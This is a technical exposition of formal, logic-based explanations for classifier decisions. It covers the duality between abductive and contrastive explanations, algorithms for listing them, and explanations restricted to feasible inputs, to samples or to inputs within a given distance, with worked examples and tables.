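A hitting set of a collection of sets intersects every set in the collection, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. A set that intersects every CXp also intersects every difference set, since each difference set contains a CXp. The weak AXps are therefore the hitting sets of the CXps, and the AXps are the minimal hitting sets.

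Conversely, the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps. If Y is a weak CXp, it contains some D(x), which every AXp intersects, so Y intersects every AXp. If Y is not a weak CXp, no counterexample agrees with v on all the features outside Y, so those features form a weak AXp. This weak AXp contains an AXp that Y does not intersect. The two-way relation is called minimal-hitting-set duality, and its proof assumes nothing about R except that it contains v.

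Izza and colleagues give an example with three numerical features. Features 1 and 3 take values in {−0.5, 0, 0.5, 1}, and feature 2 takes values in {0, 0.5, 1}. The instance is v = (1, 1, 1), which has class 1. Only four inputs have class 0.

| Counterexample | Difference set | l₁ distance from v |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | {1, 2} | 1 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | {2, 3} | 1 |
| (−0.5, 1, 1) | {1} | 1.5 |
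| (1, 1, −0.5) | {3} | 1.5 |

The explanations depend on which of these inputs the ball contains.

| ε | CXps | AXps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | {1}, {3} | {1, 3} |
| At least 1 but below 1.5 | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | {2}, {1, 3} |
| Below 1 | None | ∅ |

When ε is 1.5, the difference sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} are not minimal, and every AXp must fix both feature 1 and feature 3. When ε is 1, only the two counterexamples that change feature 2 remain, so fixing feature 2 is enough. The smaller ball therefore has the AXp {2}, which shares no feature with {1, 3}.

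### Where the duality comes from

The theorem comes from work on finding faults in machines. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) considers a system whose observed behaviour is inconsistent with its design. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the design and the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that all the others could be working. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. In one example, a faulty adder circuit with five gates has the minimal conflict sets {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁}, so its diagnoses are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}.

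Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) transferred the result to classifiers in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They replaced "component i is working" with xᵢ = vᵢ, and the design and the observation with the encoded classifier and the false claim that the class is not c. A conflict set then becomes a weak AXp, and a diagnosis becomes a CXp. Adding x ∈ R to the background gives the version for any R.

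Their theorem covers only the question "why not any other class?". Someone may instead ask why the classifier returned c and not one particular class d. If we count only the counterexamples in class d, the same argument yields sets of features that rule out d. With more than two classes, ruling out d is weaker than guaranteeing c.

The duality also reveals a slip in the 2020 paper. For the short new message from a known author, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only AXp, "by inspection of the decision tree". But the CXps, {length} and {thread, author}, have two minimal hitting sets: {length, thread} and {length, author}. The second is also an AXp, because the person reads every short message from a known author. This AXp is easy to overlook because the tree does not test the author on this message's path.

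For distances, Huang and Marques-Silva state the duality for any norm and any ε > 0, with a short direct proof. Izza and colleagues restate it and add the case in which the ball contains no counterexample. If an input x within distance ε of v has a difference set that is a weak CXp, the definition guarantees only that some counterexample lies within ε of v. Both papers claim that some counterexample is at least as close to v as x is, which is false as written. In the example above with ε = 1.5, the input (0.5, 1, 1) lies at distance 0.5 and its difference set {1} is a weak CXp, but the nearest counterexample is at distance 1. The duality needs only a counterexample within ε.

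### Reading one kind of explanation from the other

The admissions classifier rejects ten of its sixteen possible inputs. For the applicant with work experience (W), new-applicant status (N), a passed exam (E) and good grades (G), these ten counterexamples have ten difference sets, of which five are minimal:

{W, N}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {N, G} and {E, G}.

The minimal hitting sets of these CXps are the three AXps already found: {W, G}, {W, N, E} and {N, E, G}. {N, E} is the only pair that is not a CXp, because changing those two features leaves work experience and good grades in place.

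A feature belongs to every AXp exactly when it forms a CXp on its own. No single feature is a CXp for the admissions applicant, so no feature appears in all three AXps. Marques-Silva notes that a feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp. If a feature belonged to no CXp, removing it from a hitting set would leave a hitting set, so no minimal hitting set could contain it. The same argument works with AXps and CXps swapped.

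The size of a smallest CXp is the l₀ distance from v to the nearest counterexample, meaning the smallest number of features changed by any counterexample in R. A smallest AXp is a minimum-size hitting set of the CXps. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing such a set is NP-hard, but that optimisation solvers can do it in practice, often faster than a direct search for a smallest explanation.

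### When R contains no counterexample

If every input in R has class c, there are no difference sets to intersect, so the empty set is a weak AXp. It is the only AXp because every other set contains it. There is no CXp, since no admissible change alters the class. The duality still holds because the empty set is the only minimal hitting set of the empty collection of CXps, and the collection of AXps has no hitting set, since no set can intersect the empty set.

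An AXp cannot be empty over 𝔽, because κ is not constant. It can easily be empty when R is a small ball or a dataset with few members near the class boundary, and it is always empty when R = {v}. An empty AXp is a valid answer, meaning that the decision is the same throughout R with no feature fixed. It does not mean that the classifier ignores its inputs.

The deletion procedure needs no special treatment in this case, since it removes every feature and returns the empty set. But a program that looks for a CXp must first check that a counterexample exists, as Izza and colleagues point out, because otherwise there is no CXp.

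### Listing every explanation

We can use duality to list all the explanations of a decision. The simplest method is to find every CXp and then compute all their minimal hitting sets, which works well when there are few CXps. In the earlier example with 40 features in 20 pairs, where each pair must contain at least one 1, the CXps for the all-ones input are the 20 pairs, and they determine all 1,048,576 AXps. But if the classifier requires at least one pair to consist of two 1s, there are 20 AXps and 1,048,576 CXps.

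A more flexible method finds both kinds of explanation together. It adapts MARCO, an algorithm that *Enumerating Infeasibility* (Liffiton and Malik, 2013) presented for inconsistent sets of constraints. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses it for distance-restricted explanations. The method repeats the following steps.

1. Choose a set X of features to fix that meets all the requirements collected so far. At the start there are none.
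2. Check whether X is a weak AXp.
3. If it is, reduce it to an AXp and report that. Every later choice must leave out at least one feature of this AXp.
4. If it is not, the features outside X form a weak CXp. Reduce this to a CXp and report it. Every later choice must include at least one feature of this CXp.

The algorithm stops when no set meets all the requirements. On the three-feature example with ε = 1, it might run like this:

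| Features fixed | Result of the check | Explanation reported | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Counterexample (0.5, 0.5, 1) | CXp {1, 2} | Fix 1 or 2 |
| 1 | Counterexample (1, 0.5, 0.5) | CXp {2, 3} | Fix 2 or 3 |
| 2 | No counterexample | AXp {2} | Leave 2 free |
| 1, 3 | No counterexample | AXp {1, 3} | Leave 1 or 3 free |

No other choice is possible, because if feature 2 is free, features 1 and 3 must both be fixed to meet the first two requirements, and that violates the last.

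The algorithm cannot stop before it has reported every AXp and CXp. An unreported AXp would meet every requirement, because it intersects every CXp and contains no other AXp. If a CXp Y were unreported, the set of features outside Y would meet every requirement. That set contains no AXp, because every AXp intersects Y, and it intersects every other CXp, because no other CXp lies inside Y.

Each round outputs a new explanation, so the total time depends on how many there are. In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues used a similar algorithm to list every explanation over 𝔽 for models with 50 small decision trees per class. The table gives averages per decision.

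| Dataset | AXps | CXps | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
| German (credit) | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |
| Spambase (ten words per email) | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |

Listing every explanation was thus feasible for these models, although the slowest decision in the German dataset took 193 seconds. There were more CXps than AXps, but the CXps were shorter, and the authors suggest that users may prefer them for that reason. However, a CXp names only the features to change and not their new values, which a user may also need.

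For larger models, a complete list may be infeasible. Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*, argue that a partial list is still valuable when there are too many minimal sets to enumerate. Ignatiev and colleagues computed a partial list for a tree model that separates real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real 6, many of the pixels that SHAP had marked as important were CXps of size one, so changing any one of them could make the model classify the image as fake. Several were at the edge of the image, where some generated digits have stray grey pixels, which suggests that the model had learned to detect a flaw in the generator. For each of 100 images, they also collected the pixels in the 100 smallest CXps, an average of about 60 pixels per image, and compared them with the same number of top SHAP pixels. The overlap averaged 40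 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for two random selections.

A list of explanations can also be turned into feature scores. Izza and Marques-Silva score each feature by the share of the listed CXps that contain it. For the admissions applicant, work experience and grades each score 3/5 and the other two features 2/5, which is the same ranking SHAP gives. Using AXps instead gives all four features 2/3. The two scores can therefore rank features differently, even though the AXps and the CXps determine each other.

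## Explanations restricted to feasible or sampled inputs

An unrestricted abductive explanation must hold even for inputs that cannot exist. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* argues that this makes explanations longer than necessary, because a solver that treats features as independent also checks combinations of values that never appear in practice. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, give a medical example. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, "the patient takes A but not B" gives no more information than "the patient takes A". An unrestricted explanation may still need both parts, because the classifier also assigns a class to an imaginary patient who takes both drugs.

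Similarly, the only counterexample that supports a contrastive explanation may be an impossible input, in which case nobody could make the change the explanation describes.

Some constraints on the inputs are facts about the world, and others are rules people made, such as course prerequisites. Many arise from how people prepare data. One-hot encoding, for example, replaces the month with twelve binary features, exactly one of which is 1. These features have 4,096 combinations of values, but only 12 represent a month.

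### Checking only the feasible inputs

Let γ(x) mean that x satisfies all the stated constraints. Inputs that satisfy them are called feasible, and v must be one of them. A set X of features is a weak AXp over the feasible inputs if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (γ(x) and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c.

This is the general definition with R equal to the set of feasible inputs. AXps and smallest AXps over R follow as before.

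Gorji and Rubin arrive at the same definition for yes-or-no features and two classes by treating the classifier as a partial function that has no output for infeasible inputs. One of their requirements is that an explanation not depend on what the classifier does with such inputs. Real classifiers return a class for them anyway, so a program that computes explanations has to override that class.

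Gorji and Rubin prove that treating every infeasible input as a member of class c gives exactly the AXps over the feasible inputs. This replaces the condition κ(x) = c with γ(x) → κ(x) = c, so any program that finds unrestricted explanations can find domain-restricted ones if it receives the altered function. If infeasible inputs were instead treated as outside class c, each would be a counterexample, and an explanation would have to fix enough features to rule them all out. The altered function depends on the class being explained, since explaining a member of another class d means treating the infeasible inputs as members of d.

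### Shortlisting graduates for an interview

In Gorji and Rubin's main example, a company uses a classifier to shortlist computer science graduates for a job interview. The four features record whether a candidate took Logic (L), Knowledge Representation (K), Probability (P) and Artificial Intelligence (A). The degree has three rules: every student takes Probability or Logic, Artificial Intelligence requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires Artificial Intelligence or Logic. These rules make only nine of the sixteen inputs feasible. Each input lists the features in the order L, K, P, A.

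| | Class "shortlist" | Class "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 0011, 0111, 1100, 1110, 1111 | 0010, 1000, 1010, 1011 |
| Infeasible | 0110, 1101 | 0000, 0001, 0100, 0101, 1001 |

Candidate 0011 took only Probability and Artificial Intelligence. Over 𝔽, the counterexamples 0001, 0010 and 1011 each differ from this candidate in a single feature (P, A and L respectively), so every weak AXp must fix all three. Fixing them is also enough, because the only other matching input, 0111, is in the class "shortlist". The only AXp over 𝔽 is therefore L = 0, P = 1, A = 1.

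The counterexample 0001 represents a student who took Artificial Intelligence without Probability, which the degree forbids. Once this counterexample is excluded, P no longer has to be in the explanation. The four feasible counterexamples have the difference sets {A}, {L}, {L, A} and {L, P, A}, so the only AXp over the feasible inputs is L = 0, A = 1. The set {P} also stops being a contrastive explanation, because dropping Probability alone would break the degree's rules.

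The other shortlisted candidates have shorter explanations too.

| Candidate | AXps over 𝔽 | AXps over the feasible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 | L = 0, P = 1, A = 1 | L = 0, A = 1 |
| 0111 | L = 0, P = 1, A = 1; or K = 1, P = 1 | L = 0, A = 1; or K = 1 |
| 1100 | L = 1, K = 1 | K = 1 |
| 1110 | L = 1, K = 1; or K = 1, P = 1 | K = 1 |
| 1111 | L = 1, K = 1; or K = 1, P = 1 | K = 1 |

The last row also shows that the wrong override can make explanations longer. If we put all infeasible inputs in the class "reject", the AXps for 1111 become {L, K, P} and {K, P, A}. The infeasible input 1101 is now a counterexample to L = 1, K = 1, and 0110 is a counterexample to K = 1, P = 1. Explaining the same decision takes three features under this override, compared with two without constraints and one when they are handled correctly.

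Restricting explanations to feasible inputs can reduce an AXp from all m features to just one. For κ(x) = f₁ ∧ f₂ ∧ … ∧ fₘ and the all-ones input, the only AXp over 𝔽 contains all m features. If a constraint requires every other feature to be 1 whenever f₁ = 1, then {1} is an AXp over the feasible inputs.

### Two decision trees learned from data

Gorji and Rubin also tried the definition on real data. They trained a decision tree on 6,945 cases of traumatic head injury to predict whether a patient would make at least a moderate recovery within six months. Several features, such as age band, were one-hot encoded. For one patient with a favourable prediction, they compared the tree's path with the AXps.

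| Explanation | Conditions | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Path in the tree | Eye response 1, pupils 1, motor response 5, not age band 6, not age band 7 | 5 |
| AXp over 𝔽 | Pupils 1, motor response 5, not age band 6, not age band 7 | 4 |
| First AXp over the feasible inputs | Pupils 1, motor response 5, age band 1 | 3 |
| Second AXp over the feasible inputs | Same as the AXp over 𝔽 | 4 |

The three-feature explanation works because a patient in age band 1 cannot also be in band 6 or 7. An input in 𝔽 can have all three age features equal to 1, so fixing the band 1 feature doesn't determine the other two.

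They then compared the shortest explanations of 5,440 of the 109,120 inputs, excluding every input that has an explanation with one or two features. The shortest explanation had five features in 44 per cent of cases over 𝔽 and in 7 per cent over the feasible inputs. Because of the exclusion, these percentages describe hard cases rather than typical ones.

Their second tree determines whether player X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. Each square has two binary features, one for an X and one for an O. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports the number of explanations for a board on which X has filled the top row. There are eight over 𝔽 and eleven once a constraint forbids an X and an O in the same square. Adding the rules that X moves first and the players alternate raises the number to 46.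 Constraints can therefore produce many more explanations, although they never make the shortest one longer.

One of the 46 explanations is that the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty and the bottom-right corner contains an O. Gorji and Rubin interpret this as showing that X must have won, because O cannot have completed a line and the board is not full. They assume that the game is over, but the constraints do not require this. A board with only an X in the top-left corner and an O in the bottom-right corner is also feasible and matches the explanation. The tree classifies this board as a win for X, as the explanation correctly implies, although nobody has won.

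### Constraints mined from a dataset

Experts can write down the rules of a game or a degree, but in many domains nobody has a list of constraints. *Eliminating The Impossible* extracts constraints from the training data as if-then rules that hold without exception there. The method sets the class aside and, for each value of each feature, uses an optimisation solver to find minimal combinations of other features' values that guarantee that value throughout the data.

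The paper's example uses a simplified income dataset that includes a married man with a high-school education who works in sales and whose relationship status is "husband". A small model predicts a high income for him, and the only AXp over 𝔽 for this prediction is {education, marital status, occupation, relationship}. Under one mined rule, every husband is married. Adding this rule as a constraint makes marital status redundant, so the other three features are sufficient for the prediction.

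The same data also yield the rule that every married man is a husband. Under this rule, education, marital status, occupation and sex are also sufficient for the decision, because marital status and sex together determine that the relationship is "husband". But sex belongs to no AXp over 𝔽, so the model's decision about this man does not depend on it. Someone who saw only this set of features might wrongly conclude that the model had used the man's sex.

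A reader therefore needs to know which constraints an explanation relies on. *Eliminating The Impossible* includes a way to identify the rules behind each explanation so that a person can check whether they make sense. This check matters because a rule without exceptions in the data may still have exceptions elsewhere. *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) uses mined rules to improve both the predictions and the abductive explanations of decision trees and random forests.

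A decision tree's tests can also create constraints. Suppose a tree tests whether a person is over 30 and whether the person is over 50. If an explanation treats these tests as two yes-or-no features, the combination "over 50 but not over 30" is impossible. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* calls knowledge of such constraints a domain theory and studies how its form affects the difficulty of finding explanations.

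### Letting a detector set the domain

For images, even mined rules help little, because no short list of rules separates pictures of digits from other grids of pixels. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) instead uses a second model to identify the set of inputs of interest, called the context. A context indicator π returns 1 for inputs in the context and 0 otherwise. In practice, π would be an out-of-distribution detector, a model trained to recognise inputs unlike those the classifier is meant to handle. The definition of a weak AXp over the context is the same as for constraints, with π(x) = 1 in place of γ(x).

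Their running example is a decision tree that classifies small images as "0" or "1". Suppose a set of pixels is enough to identify a 0 among all images of these two digits. Over 𝔽, the free pixels can also form part of a cat or some other digit, and the tree may classify the resulting image as "1". If it does, the set is not a weak AXp over 𝔽, even though no image of a 0 or 1 is a counterexample. If a detector rejects such composite images, the set becomes a weak AXp.

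The definition must also require π to accept v itself, which Amir and colleagues do not state. If π rejects v, no accepted input matches v on every feature, so the set of all features meets the condition for every class.

The more serious difficulty is that π only approximates the intended context, as Amir and colleagues acknowledge. If π accepts every relevant image and some irrelevant ones, the explanation still holds throughout the intended context, because a weak AXp over a set is also a weak AXp over any subset. It may, however, be longer than necessary. If π rejects some relevant images, one of them may be a counterexample, and the explanation's guarantee then fails within the intended context. The same is true of written constraints that are too loose or too strict, so when in doubt it is safer to admit too many inputs than too few.

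A good detector may need to be far more complex than the classifier. Amir and colleagues show that this extra complexity can make explanations much harder to compute, even when the classifier is a simple tree. If the classifier and the detector are both neural networks, one can build a single network that computes the implication from π to the class, much as Gorji and Rubin do with constraints. In general, a single linear classifier cannot express the implication from one linear classifier to another.

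### Superfluous and redundant explanations

Cooper and Amgoud argue that discarding the impossible inputs solves only part of the problem. They distinguish two kinds of constraint. An integrity constraint rules out something impossible, such as a pregnant man. Some integrity constraints concern several inputs, such as the constraint that no two students have the same identity-card number, but these do not make any single input infeasible. A dependency constraint has the form "if these features have these values, then those features have those values" and must hold for every feasible input. Every dependency constraint is also an integrity constraint, since it excludes the inputs that violate it. But it also creates a relation between explanations that the definition above does not take into account.

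In the earlier example κ(x) = ¬f₁ with v = (0, 0), a constraint made {2} an AXp even though the classifier does not use feature 2. Cooper and Amgoud accept that this explanation is logically correct but call it superfluous, because it reflects only a correlation between the features.

Their next example shows that one AXp can make another redundant. Let f₁ = 1 mean that a person is a woman and f₂ = 1 that the person is pregnant, with the constraint that only women can be pregnant. The classifier is κ(x) = f₁ ∨ f₂. A pregnant woman, v = (1, 1), has class 1 and two AXps over the feasible inputs: {1}, because she is a woman, and {2}, because she is pregnant. The second adds nothing to the first, since the classifier assigns class 1 to all women, including those who are pregnant.

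The number of such explanations can be enormous. Consider n yes-or-no features and the classifier κ(x) = fₙ, which simply returns the last one. Let k = ⌊n/2⌋, meaning n/2 rounded down, and suppose that in every feasible input fₙ is 1 exactly when at least k of the other n − 1 features are 1. For the all-ones input, {n} is the only AXp over 𝔽. Over the feasible inputs, any k of the other features also form an AXp. Fixing them at 1 forces fₙ to be 1, whereas if only k − 1 of them are fixed, all the rest can be 0 and the class changes. Every other weak AXp contains one of these sets, so the number of AXps is

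C(n − 1, k) + 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For n = 21, this gives C(20, 10) + 1 = 184,757 explanations of a classifier that reads one feature. Cooper and Amgoud print the number as C(n, k), which would be 352,716, but their own description of the explanations gives the smaller figure. The error does not affect their argument, because both numbers grow exponentially with n.

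### Choosing explanations by coverage

Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing explanations by their coverage. The coverage of X in R, written cov(X), is the set of inputs in R that agree with v on X. A set X′ subsumes X if cov(X) is a subset of cov(X′), so that X′ applies wherever X does. It strictly subsumes X if cov(X′) also contains an input outside cov(X). Every subset of X subsumes X, because fixing fewer features never shrinks the coverage. Over 𝔽, only subsets of X subsume X, but under constraints other sets can too. In the pregnancy example, {1} covers both feasible women and {2} covers only the pregnant one, so {1} strictly subsumes {2} although neither set contains the other.

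They define three kinds of explanation, each narrower than the one before.

| Explanation | Definition |
|---|---|
| Coverage-based | A weak AXp over R that no weak AXp over R strictly subsumes |
| Minimal coverage-based | A coverage-based explanation with no proper subset that is also coverage-based |
| Preferred coverage-based | One chosen representative from each group of minimal coverage-based explanations with equal coverage |

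The first definition is enough to remove the surplus explanations in all three examples. For the pregnant woman, only the explanation {1} remains. For κ(x) = ¬f₁, the set {1} covers two feasible inputs and {2} covers only one of these, so {2} is removed. In the example with 21 features, {21} covers all 616,666 feasible inputs of class 1, while each set of ten other features covers only 1,024 of them, so only {21} remains of the 184,757 explanations.

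Minimality is still necessary because a set can include a superfluous feature without losing coverage. For the graduate 0011, the sets {L, A} and {L, P, A} cover the same two feasible candidates because everyone who took Artificial Intelligence also took Probability. Both sets are coverage-based, but only {L, A} is minimal.

Every minimal coverage-based explanation is an AXp over R. If a proper subset of it were a weak AXp, that subset would subsume it, but not strictly, because the original explanation is coverage-based. The two would then have the same coverage, so the subset would also be coverage-based, contradicting minimality. The converse fails, as the redundant explanation {2} shows. Without constraints, the minimal coverage-based explanations are exactly the ordinary AXps.

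The third definition deals with ties. Cooper and Amgoud describe three features where f₃ = 1 exactly when f₁ = f₂ = 1. The feasible inputs are therefore (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). To complete the example, let κ(x) = f₃ and v = (1, 1, 1).

| Fixed features | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | v only | Minimal coverage-based |
| {1, 2} | v only | Minimal coverage-based |
| {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | v only | Coverage-based but not minimal |

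The definition allows either {3} or {1, 2} as a preferred explanation, so it may keep {1, 2} and discard {3} even though the classifier uses only feature 3. Comparing coverage can remove a superfluous explanation when the dependency holds in only one direction, as it does from pregnancy to sex. When two sets of values always occur together, they have the same coverage, so comparing coverage cannot show which of them the classifier uses.

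"Largest coverage" means largest by set inclusion, not by number of inputs. The graduate 0111 has the AXps {K}, which covers four feasible candidates, and {L, A}, which covers two. Both are coverage-based because only {L, A} covers the candidate 0011. *Coverage Reasons*, a software documentation page from the French computer science laboratory CRIL, describes a coverage-based explanation as covering as many inputs as possible, which is accurate only in the sense of inclusion.

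In their 2021 version, Gorji and Rubin considered requiring explanations to be as general as possible, as Cooper and Amgoud do, but left the requirement out because it can eliminate shorter explanations. In their head-injury example, one explanation has three features and applies only to age band 1, while another has four features and applies to bands 1 to 5. Cooper and Amgoud's definitions discard the shorter explanation because the longer one strictly subsumes it. The patient may well prefer "you are in the youngest age band" to "you are not in either of the two oldest", but a doctor who wants to know how widely the model applies the same reasoning would prefer the second. Gorji and Rubin return both because choosing between them requires an assumption about what the user values.

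They do agree with Cooper and Amgoud about ties, and keep one representative of each group of explanations with the same coverage. For the same patient, they found eight explanations but only two different coverages. For example, fixing "pupils 1" at 1 is equivalent to fixing the other two pupil features at 0.

### Explanations from a sample

A sample-based explanation uses a finite list of inputs as R, along with the class the classifier gives each one. The list may be the training data or a set of generated inputs. X is a weak AXp over the sample if every sampled input that agrees with v on X has the same class as v. Checking this takes one pass through the list and requires no knowledge of how the classifier works, so the method applies to any black box.

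Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, require v to be in the sample, while Cooper and Amgoud do not. This difference does not change which sets are weak AXps, because v cannot be a counterexample to its own explanation. Cooper and Amgoud assume that every class occurs in the sample, which ensures that there is at least one counterexample and therefore that the empty set is never an explanation.

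Mathematically, a sample-based explanation is a domain-restricted one whose constraints allow only the sampled inputs. But inputs outside the sample are usually possible, so an explanation may fail on them. Cooper and Amgoud show this with the classifier κ(x) = (f₁ ∧ f₂) ∨ (f₃ ∧ f₄) and a sample of six inputs. They explain the class of v = (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Input | Class | Difference from v, for counterexamples |
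|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | {1, 3, 4} |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | {1, 3} |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | {1, 4} |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | |

Over 𝔽, the AXps are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, one for each half of the formula. Over the sample, the minimal difference sets are {1, 3} and {1, 4}, so the AXps are {1} and {3, 4}. The explanation {1} means that f₁ = 1 is enough for class 1. This holds in the sample only because no sampled input has f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0. It fails over 𝔽, where three of the eight inputs with f₁ = 1 have class 0, including (1, 0, 0, 0).

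Every weak AXp over 𝔽 is also a weak AXp over any sample, but the sample may add false ones. If a false one is a proper subset of a correct AXp, the correct one is no longer minimal. Here {1, 2} is still a weak AXp over the sample, but it is not an AXp because {1} is also a weak AXp over the sample.

More data can expose such errors. Amgoud and colleagues use a classifier that returns 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1. For v = (0, 0) and a dataset that contains only v and (0, 1), the set {2} is an AXp. Adding (1, 0), which also has class 1, refutes it. However, more data does not always mean fewer AXps. If we add (1, 0, 0, 0) to the sample of six, {1} fails and the AXps become {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. Two of these, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, are still wrong over 𝔽. Both were already weak AXps, but they were not minimal until {1} failed.

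Cooper and Amgoud also define sample-based versions of the three coverage-based explanations, in which coverage counts only the inputs in the sample. These versions sometimes exclude sample-based AXps that are false over 𝔽. For κ(x) = ¬f₁, v = (0, 1) and the sample {(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0)}, the sample-based AXps are {1} and {2}, but {2} is false over 𝔽 since (1, 1) has class 0. Because {1} covers two sampled inputs and {2} covers only one of these, {1} is the only coverage-based explanation.

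In the sample of six, comparing coverage does not rule out the false explanation {1}. {1} covers (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1), while {3, 4} covers (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so neither subsumes the other. The correct explanation {1, 2} covers the same sampled inputs as {1}, but minimality rules it out because {1} is shorter.

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) call sample-based explanations "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". They use these explanations to compute a different kind of SHAP score. Their score measures how often fixing a feature turns an insufficient set of features into a weak AXp over the sample, whereas the usual score measures how fixing the feature changes the expected output. To compare the two, they recorded the inputs that the SHAP tool drew and used them as their sample. The two rankings of the most important features had essentially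 no correlation. Different data cannot explain this, since both methods used the same inputs, but the result does not show that the new ranking is correct for the classifier on other inputs.

Mined rules offer a compromise between a sample and the whole input space. Every input in the training data satisfies them, and so do many inputs outside it. An explanation that holds for all inputs satisfying the rules therefore makes a stronger claim than a sample-based one. How much stronger depends on how many rules the miner keeps. With yes-or-no features, a long enough rule can exclude any single input absent from the data, so keeping every rule that holds in the data would exclude all such inputs and make the explanations sample-based. *Eliminating The Impossible* limits the extraction mainly to save time, having found that some long or rarely applicable rules never shortened an explanation. The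 limit also has the benefit of keeping admissible some inputs that are merely missing from the data.

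## Explanations restricted to inputs within a given distance

Another way to limit the admissible inputs is to include only those within a given distance of v, which requires no rules or dataset. This suits neural networks with many continuous features, where an unrestricted explanation often has to fix almost every feature. It also lets an explainer use existing programs that search for adversarial examples.

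### The definition and its unrestricted case

Huang and Marques-Silva introduced the definition in its general form, and Izza and colleagues developed it further. Choose a distance lₚ and a radius ε > 0. A set X of features is a weak AXp within distance ε of v if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X and ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = c,

where ‖x − v‖ₚ is the lₚ distance between x and v. This is the general definition with R equal to the ball of radius ε, so AXps and smallest AXps follow as before. Fixed features add nothing to the distance, which means that ε limits only the free ones. Every counterexample is now an adversarial example that keeps the fixed values. Izza and colleagues accordingly describe a distance-restricted AXp as an irreducible sufficient reason for the model to have no adversarial example at that distance.

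Under l₀, the radius is the maximum number of features that can change, so radius m gives the unrestricted definition. A smaller whole-number radius k allows only counterexamples that change at most k features, so the remaining contrastive explanations (CXps) are the unrestricted ones with at most k features. In the admissions example, the applicant with all four features has five CXps, each with two features. With k = 1, none of them remains and the only AXp is the empty set. With k = 2, all five remain, so the AXps are the same as over 𝔽, even though the ball does not contain every input.

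For the other distances, a finite radius covers 𝔽 if every feature has a bounded range, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) points out. A hardness proof in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) relies on this, setting ε above 1 so that the ball contains every input made of zeros and ones. If a feature can take any real value, no l∞ ball covers 𝔽. The explanations still stop changing at some finite radius, because only finitely many sets of features can fail.

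### Optimal robust explanations of text

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny et al., 2021) introduced bounded changes to formal explainability earlier, to explain networks that classify text as positive or negative. Each word enters such a network as an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar roles close together. The paper defines a feature as a whole word, so fixing a word fixes all the numbers in its embedding (five per word in the experiments).

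Each free word may take any value in a perturbation set around its embedding. This set is either an ε-ball or a nearest-neighbour box, which is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k closest words. Suppose that embeddings are two-dimensional, with "film" at (0, 0) and its closest neighbours, "movie" and "picture", at (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3). If "film" counts as its own nearest neighbour, the box for k = 3 runs from −0.1 to 0.2 on the first axis and from 0 to 0.3 on the second.

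An explanation that holds for these boxes guarantees the class whichever neighbours replace the free words. The guarantee also covers points such as (0.2, 0.3), which are not the embedding of any word. This can make the explanation longer than word replacement alone would require, but boxes make verification faster. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments, partly because they found k easier to interpret and tune than ε.

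They call a weak AXp over these sets a robust explanation. Each word is given a positive cost, and an optimal robust explanation is one with the lowest total cost. If all words have the same cost, this is a smallest AXp. If costs differ, it may contain more words than a smallest AXp, but it is still an AXp, because removing an unnecessary word would lower the total cost.

The same search can require an explanation to include or exclude particular words. Excluding words provides a test for bias. A review's class should not depend on the director's name, so some explanation should exist without it. If none does, changing only the name, within its perturbation set, can change the class. The result depends on the size of the sets, because a larger set can only add ways to change the class. One of the paper's two main examples of bias uses k = 27 and the other uses k = 375, which counts many more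 words as similar.

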